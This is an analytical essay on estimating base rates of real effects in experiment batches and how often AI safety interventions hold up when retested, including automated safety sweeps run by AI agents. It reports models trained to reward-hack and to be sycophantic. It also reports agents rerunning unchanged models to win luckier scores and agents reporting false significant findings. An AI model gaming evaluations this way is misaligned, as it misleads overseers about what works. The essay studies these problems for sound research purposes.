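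Small test sets cause a further problem, because only a few p-values are possible. Suppose an intervention changes the result on just four test items. If it has no effect on average, it is equally likely to win or lose each one, and a one-sided sign test gives a p-value above 0.5 whenever it wins two or fewer. This happens 69% of the time, rather than the 50% that the estimate assumes, so a batch of such tests would give an estimated null share of 138%. Xiang, Soloff and Fithian (2025), in *A frequentist local false discovery rate*, describe how to fix this for p-values that come in equal steps, by replacing each one with a random number between it and the next lower step. This also works for the sign test, though its steps are unequal.

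### Subtracting the noise

The null share can also be misleading because it forces every effect into one of two groups. A second method estimates how much the true effects vary. Measured effects differ partly because the interventions differ and partly because of noise. If the noise is independent of the true effects, the two variances add up, so

true spread² = observed spread² − noise²

where each spread is a standard deviation. Suppose the measured effects in a batch have a standard deviation of 5 points, and repeated runs show that noise alone would produce 4. The true spread is then √(25 − 16), or 3 points, and only 9/25, or 36%, of the observed variance is real.

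Chance error in a shared baseline doesn't affect this method, because it shifts every measured effect by the same amount and leaves the spread unchanged. The noise estimate should therefore exclude the baseline's own noise. But the method is very sensitive to that estimate. If the noise were 4.5 points instead of 4, only 19% of the variance would be real, and at 5 points none would be.

The spread of true effects alone doesn't determine the base rate either. Suppose the average effect is zero and the smallest worthwhile gain is 2 points. If the true effects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points, about 25% of the interventions are worthwhile. But the standard deviation would also be 3 points if 96% of the interventions did nothing, 2% gained 15 points and 2% lost 15, and the base rate would then be 2%. To tell these cases apart, a team has to look at the shape of the distribution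 of measured effects, especially the extremes.

Schultzberg and Frånberg describe a model that combines the two approaches. It assumes that some share of the effects are exactly zero and that the rest follow a bell curve. It estimates that share and the width of the curve from past experiments. They recommend using at least 200 experiments from the same programme. Measuring many outcomes in each experiment doesn't make up for too few experiments, because outcomes from one experiment tend to be correlated.

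Pooling different kinds of experiment can also distort the estimate. In one simulation, 30% of the changes in a programme had real effects, but pooling it with a second programme raised the estimated share to about 51%. Combining tests of new optimisers with tests of reworded prompts could cause the same problem.

The spread of true effects can change even within one organisation. *Rewarding Noise* (2026) applied the variance method to product experiments before and after a change in how teams' experiments earned credit and qualified for launch. The number of tests fell by about 15% and the typical sampling error by more than 30%. The estimated spread of true effects roughly doubled on one measure, though imprecisely, and rose by about 60% on another. The estimated ratio of true spread to noise more than doubled on both, so an estimate from the earlier period would have been a poor guide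 to the later one.

### Sham interventions

Both methods depend on knowing what results worthless interventions produce. A team can measure this directly with sham interventions, which are reruns with nothing changed. Companies do the same in A/A tests, where both groups of users see the same product.

Suppose a team hides shams among 500 real interventions and puts them through the same tuning, selection and scoring. If 12% of the shams pass a test with a nominal 5% threshold, the effective false-positive rate, α*, is about 12%. Suppose 100 of the real interventions also pass. If all 500 were worthless, about 60 would still pass, so at least 40 of the gains are probably real. If the team had used the nominal rate instead, it would have expected 25 false gains and concluded that at least 75 were real.

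Sham methods can also reveal unequal tuning, which p-values can't. The team gives a copy of the baseline a new name and the full tuning budget a new method would get, then compares it with the original baseline. If the copy scores higher, the extra tuning is responsible.

Precise estimates require many shams. If 6 out of 50 pass, α* could plausibly be from 5% to 24%, and at 24% all 100 gains in the example could be false. With 24 passes out of 200, the range narrows to about 8–17%. *Phantom Gains* demonstrated the problem by evaluating an unchanged model 11 times and measuring how often it appeared to solve problems it had previously failed. This rate ranged from 2.2% to 9.8%, depending on which four of the 11 evaluations were used. A researcher who had only the four that gave 2.2% could have mistaken a rate of 5% for real learning.

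Shams also have to use the same benchmark as the real interventions. As *Phantom Gains* points out, only problems near the limit of a model's ability are likely to switch between solved and unsolved, and some benchmarks have many more of these than others.

An exact rerun may also understate the noise. If the software is fully deterministic, the rerun gives an identical score, even though rewording the prompt without changing its meaning might change dozens of answers. Such a rewording would be a better sham for prompt changes, although nobody can be certain in advance that it has no effect on average.

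### Null shares in online experiments

The best-known estimates come from companies' tests of changes to their websites. Berman and Van den Bulte (2022), in *False Discovery in A/B Testing*, analysed 4,964 effects from 2,766 experiments on a commercial testing platform. They estimate that about 70% of the effects were true nulls. Using three methods, they also estimate that 18–25% of the results significant at the 5% level were false discoveries, as were 28–37% of those significant at the 10% level.

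They attribute these false shares mostly to the large number of true nulls, not to low power, and a rough calculation supports them. If 70% of the nulls tested are true and 21% of the results significant at the 5% level are false, power is about 0.45. Raising power to 0.8 would reduce the false share to 13%. Halving the share of true nulls, with power still at 0.45, would reduce it to 6%.

The tests were two-sided, so the other 30% of effects include any harmful ones. If any of the changes made things worse, the base rate of improvements is below 30%.

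Agreement between papers on this figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the papers overlap in their authors and sources. Berman and Van den Bulte also co-wrote the 2018 study of early stopping, which put the null share at about 75%. Schultzberg (2026), in *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner*, argues that most product changes do not move the metrics that companies track, but takes the 70% figure from Berman and Van den Bulte.

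Schultzberg reports new data from 1,296 experiments at Spotify, with 1,840 comparisons between a changed version and a control. Between 23% and 32% of the changes qualified for launch, depending on how strictly he corrected for multiple tests. The data include rollouts, in which a team only checks that a change does no damage, so this range doesn't measure how often changes are improvements.

### False findings about nudges

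Xiang and colleagues applied Storey's method to experiments on nudges, which are attempts to influence people's behaviour without restricting their options or changing their financial incentives. Other researchers had collected 447 of these experiments from the psychology literature. Journals probably publish too few failures for a count of all the p-values to be reliable, so Xiang and colleagues used only the 261 significant positive results, which all had one-sided p-values below 0.025. They multiplied these p-values by 40 to spread them over the range from 0 to 1, then applied the method as usual.

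The result was about 28%, or roughly 73 false findings among the 261. This is the share of significant findings that are false, not the share of all the nudges researchers tried that were worthless. If only 2.5% of worthless nudges reached significance, 73 false findings would require about 2,900 worthless nudges, more than six times the number of experiments in the collection. Either many failures went unpublished, or flexible analysis made far more than 2.5% of worthless nudges appear significant. The 28% may also be too high, since weak but real effects often produce p-values just below the threshold.

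The false findings were concentrated among the weaker results. When Xiang and colleagues set a stricter threshold, aiming for a false share of 10%, 202 results remained. They estimate that 0.6% of the results in the half with the smallest p-values were false, compared with 22% in the other half.

### Do these figures apply to machine learning?

A null share of 70% is probably too high for some kinds of machine-learning research. In Narang and colleagues' comparison of Transformer variants, only about a quarter scored close enough to the baseline to be true nulls, and most of the rest were worse. Changing a model's architecture or rewriting a good prompt can easily hurt performance, whereas many changes to a web page don't affect what customers buy.

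The share of changes that fail to help may be more similar across these fields. It is at least 70% in Berman and Van den Bulte's data, and 43 of the 51 Transformer variants (84%) were not clearly better than the baseline. But the similarity could be a coincidence, and the Transformer figure comes mostly from published methods that were not tuned separately.

The nudge result is closer to a survival rate for published machine-learning gains, because both concern findings that had already passed a test. It implies that about 72% of the significant nudge results were real, which is higher than most of the survival rates in machine-learning re-evaluations. The two aren't directly comparable, though, because Xiang and colleagues analysed the original p-values, including any flaws in the original experiments, while the machine-learning researchers ran new comparisons with stronger baselines.

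## How often do safety interventions hold up when tested again?

Most of the re-evaluations so far measured how accurate or efficient a method made a model. Safety interventions are harder to evaluate, because a model can misbehave in many ways and a change that reduces one kind of misbehaviour may increase another.

### Consistency training and four kinds of misbehaviour

Consistency training teaches a model to respond the same way when someone rephrases or repeats a question. The model learns from its own answers, so the training needs no human-written ones. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven such methods on models they had deliberately trained to misbehave.

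The experiments used copies of seven open models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. Each copy was trained to have one of four faults. Some learned reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. Others learned sycophancy, confirming users' wrong answers to maths problems. A third group gave harmful answers on many subjects after training on risky financial advice, a fault known as emergent misalignment. The last group learned a spurious correlation, treating restaurant reviews as positive if they mentioned "ambiance".

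Africa and Mani then applied a consistency method and measured how often the fault appeared before and after. They counted a run as a success if the rate fell at all, so a method with no effect would succeed about half the time. They used five seeds for the smaller models and one for the 70-billion-parameter models.

Two of the methods use pairs of prompts, one neutral and one that adds a cue that encourages misbehaviour, such as the user's wrong guess. Activation consistency training (ACT) trains the model so that its internal activity on the second prompt matches its activity on the first. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) does the same with the model's answers. The changes below are in percentage points, and a negative number means less misbehaviour.

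| Fault | ACT: successful runs | ACT: average change | BCT: successful runs | BCT: average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 20 of 20 | −55.2 | 19 of 20 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | 19 of 20 | −17.2 | 19 of 20 | −17.5 |
| Spurious correlation | 6 of 20 | +9.5 | 14 of 20 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | 2 of 20 | +18.8 | 7 of 20 | +10.0 |

ACT was reliably successful when tested on reward hacking but harmful when tested on sycophancy. A team that ran only one of these tests would have described its own result correctly but missed that the effect reverses on the other behavior.

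The result also depends on the starting model. Earlier researchers had used ACT and BCT on ordinary models, which usually answer neutral prompts honestly, so training reinforced honest behaviour. Africa and Mani's models were already sycophantic, often even in their answers to neutral prompts. Averaged across the methods, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in Llama base models but left it almost unchanged in the instruction-tuned versions.

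Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training removes faults that take many forms and strengthens those that take one consistent form. Sycophantic answers mostly repeated the same validation and praise, while reward hacking varied widely. This hypothesis is plausible, but four faults are too few to test it well. It may also not hold at every model size, because the training increased reward hacking in single-seed runs on the largest models.

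### Was consistency responsible for the gains?

The other five methods train the model on its own answers after those answers have been selected, revised or scored. Subtracting the ACT and BCT runs from the published totals shows that these five reduced reward hacking in about 53% of runs, barely more often than a method with no effect would by chance. They reduced emergent misalignment in 64% of runs and sycophancy in 26%.

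Africa and Mani also ran a control in which they trained the model on one of its own unselected answers per prompt. The control reduced reward hacking in 70% of 20 runs and emergent misalignment in 80%, though the average reductions were only 7.1 and 0.8 points. It left sycophancy almost unchanged. Much of the benefit of the five methods therefore probably came from retraining the model on its own text. ACT and BCT reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment by far more than the control did, so those effects look real.

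The share of successes in this one study depends heavily on the standard:

| Standard | Result |
|---|---|
| The targeted fault became less common in a run | about 355 of 682 runs (52%) |
| A method reliably reduced a fault, after correction for the number of tests | 4 of 28 combinations (14%) |
| The model did not become more willing to help with harmful requests | 5 of 494 runs (1%) |

The paper gives 602 runs in total, but its counts for the four faults add up to 682. All four successes in the second row come from ACT and BCT on reward hacking and emergent misalignment. Even that evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because each set of 20 runs used at most five models and the significance test treated every run as independent.

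The last row uses StrongREJECT, a test of how far a model helps with harmful requests. Average scores rose from 0.003 to 0.113 on a scale from 0 to 1. This standard is harsh, since scores that start near zero can hardly fall. Other kinds of further training might also have had a similar effect. Still, the side effect appeared in nearly every run, and a team that measured only the targeted fault would have missed it.

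### Steering compared with a simple prompt

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour while it runs by adding a vector to its internal activity. The simplest way to make the vector is to take the model's average activity on texts that contain a concept and subtract its average activity on texts that don't. Researchers have proposed steering as a way to control models that takes little compute, but users can also control a model by giving it instructions in a prompt.

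Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *AxBench* on 500 concepts, using the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. They tuned each method separately, and chose the steering strength on half of the test instructions, then scored the results on the other half. Another language model gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so it is zero if any grade is zero.

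They also tested how well each method detects a concept in a text, measured by AUC. These are average scores for some of the methods:

| Method | Steering (0–2) | Detection (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, a learned vector | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
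| Linear probe, a simple classifier | 0.098 | 0.940 |

None of the eight activation methods matched prompting at steering. Wu and colleagues' own method, ReFT-r1, came closest. Three activation methods did slightly better than prompting at detection, including the linear probe, which was nearly useless for steering.

The poor result for sparse autoencoders drew several replies. The benchmark relied on software-written labels for the directions these tools find in a model's activity. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) instead chose directions by their effect on the model's output, which nearly tripled the steering score. In one layer of the larger model, the score reached about 0.57, which is 90.7% of the best activation method's score. Prompting scored 1.08.

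In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched sparse autoencoder directions to the tags that people put on Stack Exchange posts and kept the 50 best matches from each forum. On several forums, the sparse autoencoders then scored about as well as LoRA. When Jørgensen and Hansen used randomly chosen directions with the original labels, they got about the same low scores as Wu and colleagues. The earlier measurement was therefore sound, but it tested a weak version of the method. Prompting also improved with the simpler labels and stayed ahead.

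The gap with prompting has narrowed for learned vectors too. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RePS, which came substantially closer to matching prompting on models with 2 billion to 27 billion parameters. When used to suppress a concept, RePS also withstood adversarial prompts that defeated an ordinary instruction.

A newer comparison, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), measures side effects more fully. It tests 19 activation methods and four others, including prompting, on the same two Gemma models. Its 15 measures include the target concept, fluency, knowledge, mathematics, bias, truthfulness and refusals. It varies the steering strength to measure how much damage comes with each level of effect.

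Some of the 19 activation methods made the model express the concept more strongly than prompting did, but all of those caused more side effects overall. Learned vectors generally offered better trade-offs than vectors calculated directly from the model's activity. Steering often still worked when the prompts were not in English, but the side effects tended to be worse.

Jørgensen and Hansen point out that prompting is a hard baseline to beat because developers train these models to follow prompts. This matters in safety work, where the worry may be a model that ignores its instructions, but not to someone who only wants the best available method. Most of the concepts tested were also harmless, so the results are only indirect evidence about safety. Researchers also retest defences against deliberate attack, but those results need separate treatment because an attacker can adapt to the defence.

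### When a steering vector made models contrary

A steering vector can change a model's behaviour without acting on the intended concept. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) checked for this by comparing a vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic with hundreds of random vectors. The study scaled all the vectors to disturb the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by the same amount, and it preregistered the main tests.

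The real steering vector shifted the model's preference between answers by 4.23 units on average. Entirely random vectors shifted it by 1.12, about a quarter as much, so comparing the real vector only with no steering would have overstated the concept's role. None of 320 random vectors matched the real one, nor did any of 320 others drawn from the main directions of the model's activity.

In a stricter third comparison, Luo and colleagues rebuilt the vector 320 times after randomly swapping the desired and undesired examples within each pair. Four of the rebuilt vectors did better than the original, giving a corrected p-value of 0.016, above their threshold of 0.01. But all four pointed in nearly the same direction as the original, so this comparison could barely distinguish the original vector from a close copy.

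To pass the complete test, the vector also had to beat the random ones on the test items it helped least, and it failed to do so against all three groups. Luo and colleagues stress that this doesn't show the vector had no effect, because they don't know how often the complete test would miss a real effect. Vectors that made a model continue English text in French passed in both models tested, and vectors for reducing toxic language passed in one of two.

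Luo and colleagues found no transfer of the anti-sycophancy effect to accuracy on new factual questions in any of three models. They then tested two models on 64 facts, each presented once with the user wrong and once with the user right, and scored the answers in two ways, for four tests in total. Steering raised the score in all four tests when the user was wrong, so a study that used only mistaken users would have reported four successes. When the user was right, steering lowered the score in three of the four. In those three, the vector had apparently made the model more inclined to disagree, not more truthful.

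Steering looked better for one model when human raters judged freely written answers. It made DeepSeek-V2-Lite correct mistaken users 17 percentage points more often, with no sign of harm when the user was right. The gain for Qwen was only 2 points and could easily be chance.

An automatic grader's agreement with the human raters had an F1 score of 0.56, below the preset standard of 0.80. Wu, Yang, Africa and their colleagues all relied partly on automatic graders. Jørgensen and Hansen compared an automatic grader's ratings with students' ratings and found no clear bias towards any steering method, but their trial was small.

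### Preference-training losses

Developers use DPO and its many variants to make models more helpful and less harmful. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* found that none of the variants it tested significantly beat DPO. But it used each variant's published default settings and scored the models on school mathematics, not safety.

Relying on default settings is a serious limitation when testing safety interventions. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, 2026) found that the results of direct preference optimization (DPO) depend strongly on the learning rate and on β, which controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. It also found that validation loss was a poor guide to the best settings. Mahadik concluded that developers need to tune these settings for each model, dataset and goal.

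SimPO was the only variant that did significantly worse than DPO, trailing it by 11.5 points. This may be because β was set to 0.1. *Pre-DPO* (2025), which tuned DPO and SimPO separately, tried only 2.0 and 2.5 for SimPO's β, and *ξ-DPO* (2026) describes SimPO's two main settings as hard to choose. But β can't be the whole explanation, because SimPO came first among the methods tested on a 7-billion-parameter model with the same β of 0.1.

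A variant called IPO may be one of the modest gains that the comparison missed. It led DPO by 2.6 points over five seeds, with p = 0.06, but a software fault kept the training data in the same order for every seed. In new runs without the fault, with three seeds each, IPO led by 3.2 points. A simple t-test on the published figures gives p of about 0.007, which is still above the corrected threshold of 0.0026. At 7 billion parameters, IPO was 2.5 points behind DPO, so the advantage may exist only in smaller models.

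### Why these results don't give a base rate

Few of these comparisons combined equal tuning with many seeds:

| Comparison | How the researchers chose settings | What they repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Africa and Mani | Fixed training settings for each method | Five seeds, or one for the largest models |
| Wu and colleagues | Separate tuning for each method | 500 concepts |
| Yang and colleagues | Best of several steering strengths | 20 to 500 concepts, depending on the method and measure |
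| Luo and colleagues | Equal disturbance to unrelated text | Up to 999 random vectors in each comparison group |
| *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* | Published defaults | Five seeds |

Small samples make a count of failures hard to interpret. Suppose all 19 alternatives to DPO were truly 3 points better, which is about the lead that IPO showed. With five seeds and the noise measured for DPO, each would have about a 7% chance of passing the corrected test. The chance that none passed would be roughly one in four if the comparisons were independent, and somewhat higher in practice because they all used the same DPO runs. A result of 0 out of 19 is therefore weak evidence that the base rate of real improvements is low.

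The choice of baseline matters just as much. The steering comparisons mostly tested whether a method beat prompting. Many of the methods that failed would pass if the baseline were the same model without steering or a prompt, although Luo and colleagues showed that even a random vector can look effective by that standard. Predicting the null share in sweeps by automated alignment researchers from these results therefore requires knowing which baseline the sweep will use and which side effects will count as failures.

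## What share of true nulls should an automated safety sweep expect?

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, ran ten large sweeps of safety interventions, each for a different kind of misbehaviour, such as sycophancy, deception, reward hacking or giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with harmful requests). In each sweep, five AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

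An agent reads a survey of earlier research and a leaderboard of the methods tried so far, then proposes a training method and writes the code. A second AI system checks that the code uses no test data and no answers from a stronger model. Training takes about 30 minutes on one processor, and a separate program scores the result on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, it calculates how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score the method has closed:

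share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, and it is zero unless the method improves every benchmark. If a method has no effect and the noise is independent across benchmarks, its chance of a positive score is 1 in 8 with three benchmarks and 1 in 32 with five. The program also rejects any method that makes the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

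The agents proposed 1,601 methods, an average of 160 per failure, but the number varied widely between failures. Anthropic reports more than 150 attempts on deception, while the study's figures on training data imply at most about 45 on reward hacking.

In each sweep, Chen and colleagues picked as the winner whichever leading method did best on a benchmark the agents had never seen. They then tested the winners with Petri, a tool in which one AI model tries to provoke misbehaviour in conversation and another rates the worst thing the tested model does. Petri is a cleaner test than the benchmark because its results played no part in choosing the winners.

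In all ten sweeps, the top-ranked method beat the original model on the held-out benchmark. The winners also outperformed the original models under Petri for almost every failure and conversation length, and they worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. According to Anthropic, the winners closed 26–96% of the safety gap on the benchmarks used for the search. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these scores are biased upwards because each is the best of roughly 150.

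The winners probably also made the models worse at following instructions. Scores on the instruction-following test fell in all ten sweeps, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each fall was small enough to pass the check, which uses only 200 prompts and reliably catches only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. But if the training had no effect on this ability, all ten scores would fall only about one time in 200, even allowing for some sweeps sharing an original model.

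### Why ten successes don't reveal the base rate

Chen and colleagues plot the score of every method but don't count how many beat the original model in the ten main sweeps. The success of the winners can't fill that gap. Suppose a share π₁ of methods really work, each sweep tests 150 independent methods, and the winner is real whenever at least one method is. The chance that a sweep produces a real winner is then

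1 − (1 − π₁)^150

| Base rate | One sweep produces a real winner | All ten sweeps do |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78% | 8% |
| 3% | 99% | 90% |
| 30% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Ten successes out of ten make a base rate well below 1% unlikely, but they fit 3% nearly as well as 30% or 90%.

Methods further down the leaderboard provide better evidence. For two failures, Chen and colleagues ranked all the methods that had a positive score and passed the capability checks, then tested four of them with Petri. The second failure, prompt injection, means obeying instructions hidden in the text a model is processing. Ratings run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer:

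| Model | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| After the method at the 1st percentile | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| After the method at the 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| After a method near the median | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| After the winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The methods near the median did about as well as the winners, so most of the ranked methods probably helped. But the ranking leaves out every method that failed a capability check or didn't improve all the benchmarks, and a base rate has to include them.

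Two longer sweeps come closer to a full count. In each, a separate group of twelve agents worked on one model for a week, using Petri to score ten kinds of misbehaviour at once. All ten scores improved with 116 of 340 methods (34%) on the 32-billion-parameter model and 141 of 227 (62%) on the 72-billion-parameter model.

If the scores were independent and no method had any effect, only about one method in a thousand would improve all ten. The scores aren't independent, because they come from the same conversations and the same measurement of the original model, but many of these methods must have improved behaviour on this metric. Some did so by making the model refuse more harmless requests, which was the most common reason for rejecting a method in both sweeps. Some methods also made individual scores worse. For example, 135 of the 340 methods (40%) worsened the smaller model's score for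 help with harmful requests, though few of these losses were large enough to rule out noise.

### Easy baselines and mature ones

The conditions in these sweeps favoured success. For each failure, Chen and colleagues picked the model with the most room to improve among those that scored between 5% and 90% on every relevant safety benchmark. They also chose failures that other researchers had already studied widely, so the agents could start from techniques known to work. A sweep under these conditions should have a high base rate of real improvements.

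Even under these conditions, many sensible ideas didn't work. Chen and colleagues recruited 28 safety researchers, each with at least a year's experience and a published paper on one of the failures. The researchers proposed 30 methods for seven of the ten failures, but couldn't revise them after seeing results. For three of the seven failures, no proposal both passed the capability checks and improved every benchmark. Feedback and building on methods that had already worked therefore probably explain much of the agents' higher success rate in later attempts.

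A more mature baseline leaves less to gain. In another sweep, agents built on Claude Sonnet 5 tested over 50 solutions on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet received most of Anthropic's usual safety training. The best accepted solution closed 65% of the safety gap, while the released version of Opus 4.8 had closed 72%. None of the accepted solutions would have counted as an improvement over the released model, although some might have helped if added to its existing training.

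An earlier project had the same difficulty at larger scale. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used AI agents to find ways of training a strong model with a weaker model's judgements. When they tried one of the best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect they extracted too weak a signal from the larger model, so the idea might still work there.

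Safety interventions can also do harm. In an experiment with another automated system, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (*A3*, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on a published dataset meant to reduce sycophancy. The model became more sycophantic on their own tests and did worse on an outside benchmark. They had tuned the training settings for different data, so better settings might have avoided the harm, but an automated sweep will often combine known data with unsuitable settings. When they reused their Qwen settings on a Llama model, its score on a test of knowledge and reasoning fell from 46% to 12%.

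### Many versions of one idea

Agents often propose variations on a single idea. In the sycophancy sweep, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. In the power-seeking sweep, 95% used preference training, mostly DPO. Wen, Qiu and colleagues found that their agents quickly converged on a few approaches unless each agent received a different starting direction.

Repetition among methods makes a sweep's success rate less informative, as it did for the ideas that Si and colleagues tested. By the earlier formula for correlated runs, 150 methods whose outcomes have an average correlation of 0.5 provide only about as much information about the base rate as two independent methods.

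The agents also sometimes resubmit the same model. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating, and in 26 of those the agent reran an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. One rerun of an effective method reached the top three. Such reruns are true nulls relative to the method they repeat, even though they may be real improvements on the original model.

Later proposals in a sweep also have less to add. On average, the best score reached about 80% of its final value in the first quarter of each main sweep. The base rate of real improvements probably falls sharply if the team measures each new method against the best one so far, as with the agents that rewrite prompts.

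### A sweep of 500 interventions

Suppose a team tests 500 interventions on a model that misbehaves in 20% of test cases. Unknown to the team, 50 interventions cut the failure rate by 8 percentage points, 300 do nothing and 150 raise it by 4 points. These shares are illustrative assumptions, not estimates from the sweeps above.

The standard error of each comparison is 4 points, which is realistic for small benchmarks. A team would get the same error by testing the baseline and the changed model on 200 separate items each, and the safety benchmarks in the main sweeps averaged about 200 items. Differences between training seeds would add noise, while testing both models on the same items would reduce it.

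The table shows how many interventions the team would keep on average under two rules. The stricter rule keeps an intervention if its measured improvement is at least 6.6 points, which is the threshold for a one-sided significance test at the 5% level.

| Rule | Helpful | No effect | Harmful | Total kept | False share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything that scores better | 49 | 150 | 24 | 223 | 78% |
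| Require significance at the 5% level | 32 | 15 | 1 | 48 | 33% |

The test removes nearly all the harmful interventions and 90% of the worthless ones that the looser rule would keep. But it also rejects 18 of the 50 that help.

The intervention with the best score in this sweep would be a real improvement about 99% of the time, even though only 10% of the interventions help. Its measured improvement would average about 17 points, roughly twice the real effect. If only 10 of the 500 interventions helped and 350 did nothing, the top scorer would still be a real improvement about 80% of the time.

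If all 500 comparisons share one baseline measurement, the number kept depends heavily on the error in that measurement. With 200 items, its standard error is 2.8 points. The looser rule keeps about 353 interventions if the baseline's measured failure rate is 2.8 points too high, and about 97 if it is 2.8 points too low.

The next table varies the assumed shares while keeping the size of the effects and the standard error the same.

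| Helpful / no effect / harmful | Kept if better | False share | Kept by the 5% test | False share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% / 60% / 30% | 223 | 78% | 48 | 33% |
| 10% / 25% / 65% | 163 | 70% | 40 | 19% |
| 10% / 70% / 20% | 240 | 80% | 50 | 36% |
| 40% / 25% / 35% | 286 | 32% | 135 | 5% |
| 2% / 70% / 28% | 207 | 95% | 24 | 74% |

The false share depends much more on how many interventions help than on whether the rest are null or harmful. With the helpful share fixed at 10%, increasing the null share from 25% to 70% raises the false share under the looser rule only from 70% to 80%.

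Smaller effects would be harder to find. If the 50 helpful interventions cut the failure rate by 4 points instead of 8, the significance test would keep only 13 of them and the same 16 false gains, a false share of 55%. *On the Boundary of Admission Gates* (2026) found a similar pattern in simulated searches for profitable trading strategies. Keeping the best-looking strategies gave a false share of 24–59% when the real signals were weak, but at most 1% when they were strong. With weak signals, stricter rules adopted a strategy only 1.7–4.7% of the time.

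The 5% figure also assumes that someone fixes the test in advance. In *Inference after coding agents* (2026), AI agents that could choose their own analysis and were told that the team needed one compelling finding reported p < 0.05 nearly every time, even though there was no real effect. A correction based on many replays of each analysis lowered the false-positive rate to between 4.2% and 5.9%. Naming a significance level is a weaker remedy. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), it reduced false positives, but the agents also detected fewer real effects. Having the scoring software run the test is safer, because the agents proposing the interventions then can't influence it.

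### A range for the null share

A defensible range for the share of true nulls in an automated safety sweep is about 25–70%. This is a judgement based on related evidence, not a confidence interval, because nobody appears to have applied a method such as Storey's estimator to the complete results of such a sweep.

The lower end comes mainly from Narang and colleagues' Transformer variants, about a quarter of which scored within the noise. Like those changes, safety training usually alters the model's behaviour in some way. In the deception sweep, ratings were clearly worse than the original model's at the 1st percentile and apparently better by the 10th, so few of the ranked methods could have had no effect. That ranking excludes many failures, but it suggests that the null share could be below 25% when the original model has had little training against the targeted fault.

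The upper end comes from Berman and Van den Bulte's estimate that about 70% of effects in website experiments were true nulls. A safety sweep is more likely to resemble those experiments when the baseline is mature and the agents propose small changes, such as a slightly different mix of training data. Near-duplicate proposals also raise the null share if the team compares each new method with the current best. If reruns and trivial variations made up most of the proposals, the share could exceed 70%.

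The share of nulls also depends on the smallest gain worth counting. When the agents could use only ordinary fine-tuning on sycophancy, with any data they could build, the best of more than 150 methods closed 4.5% of the gap. A team that ignored gains below 5% would count every method in that sweep as a failure. But the best method closed 37% of the gap on one benchmark and about 1% on another, so it made a large gain on one form of sycophancy despite its low overall score.

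A team deciding what to adopt also needs to know how many interventions have no effect or do harm. In the two longer sweeps, 38% and 66% of the methods failed to improve all ten scores. Those figures are a rough guide for a sweep that starts from a model with little relevant safety training and builds on its early successes.

For a mature baseline, 80–95% true nulls is a more reasonable starting assumption. That range is broadly in line with the earlier failure rates for Transformer variants (84%), later prompt rewrites (61–96%) and, by a strict standard, consistency training (86%). The 500-intervention example, in which 90% fail to help, is closer to this case than to the sweeps by Chen and colleagues.

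All these figures describe gains on a metric, and a real gain on a metric need not be a gain in safety. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers can measure only proxies for how a deployed model will behave. Gains can also be narrow. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues scored agents on a single prompt-injection benchmark, and the winning method closed 71% of the gap there. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the same method closed 2% of the gap on one and widened it by 12% on the other.
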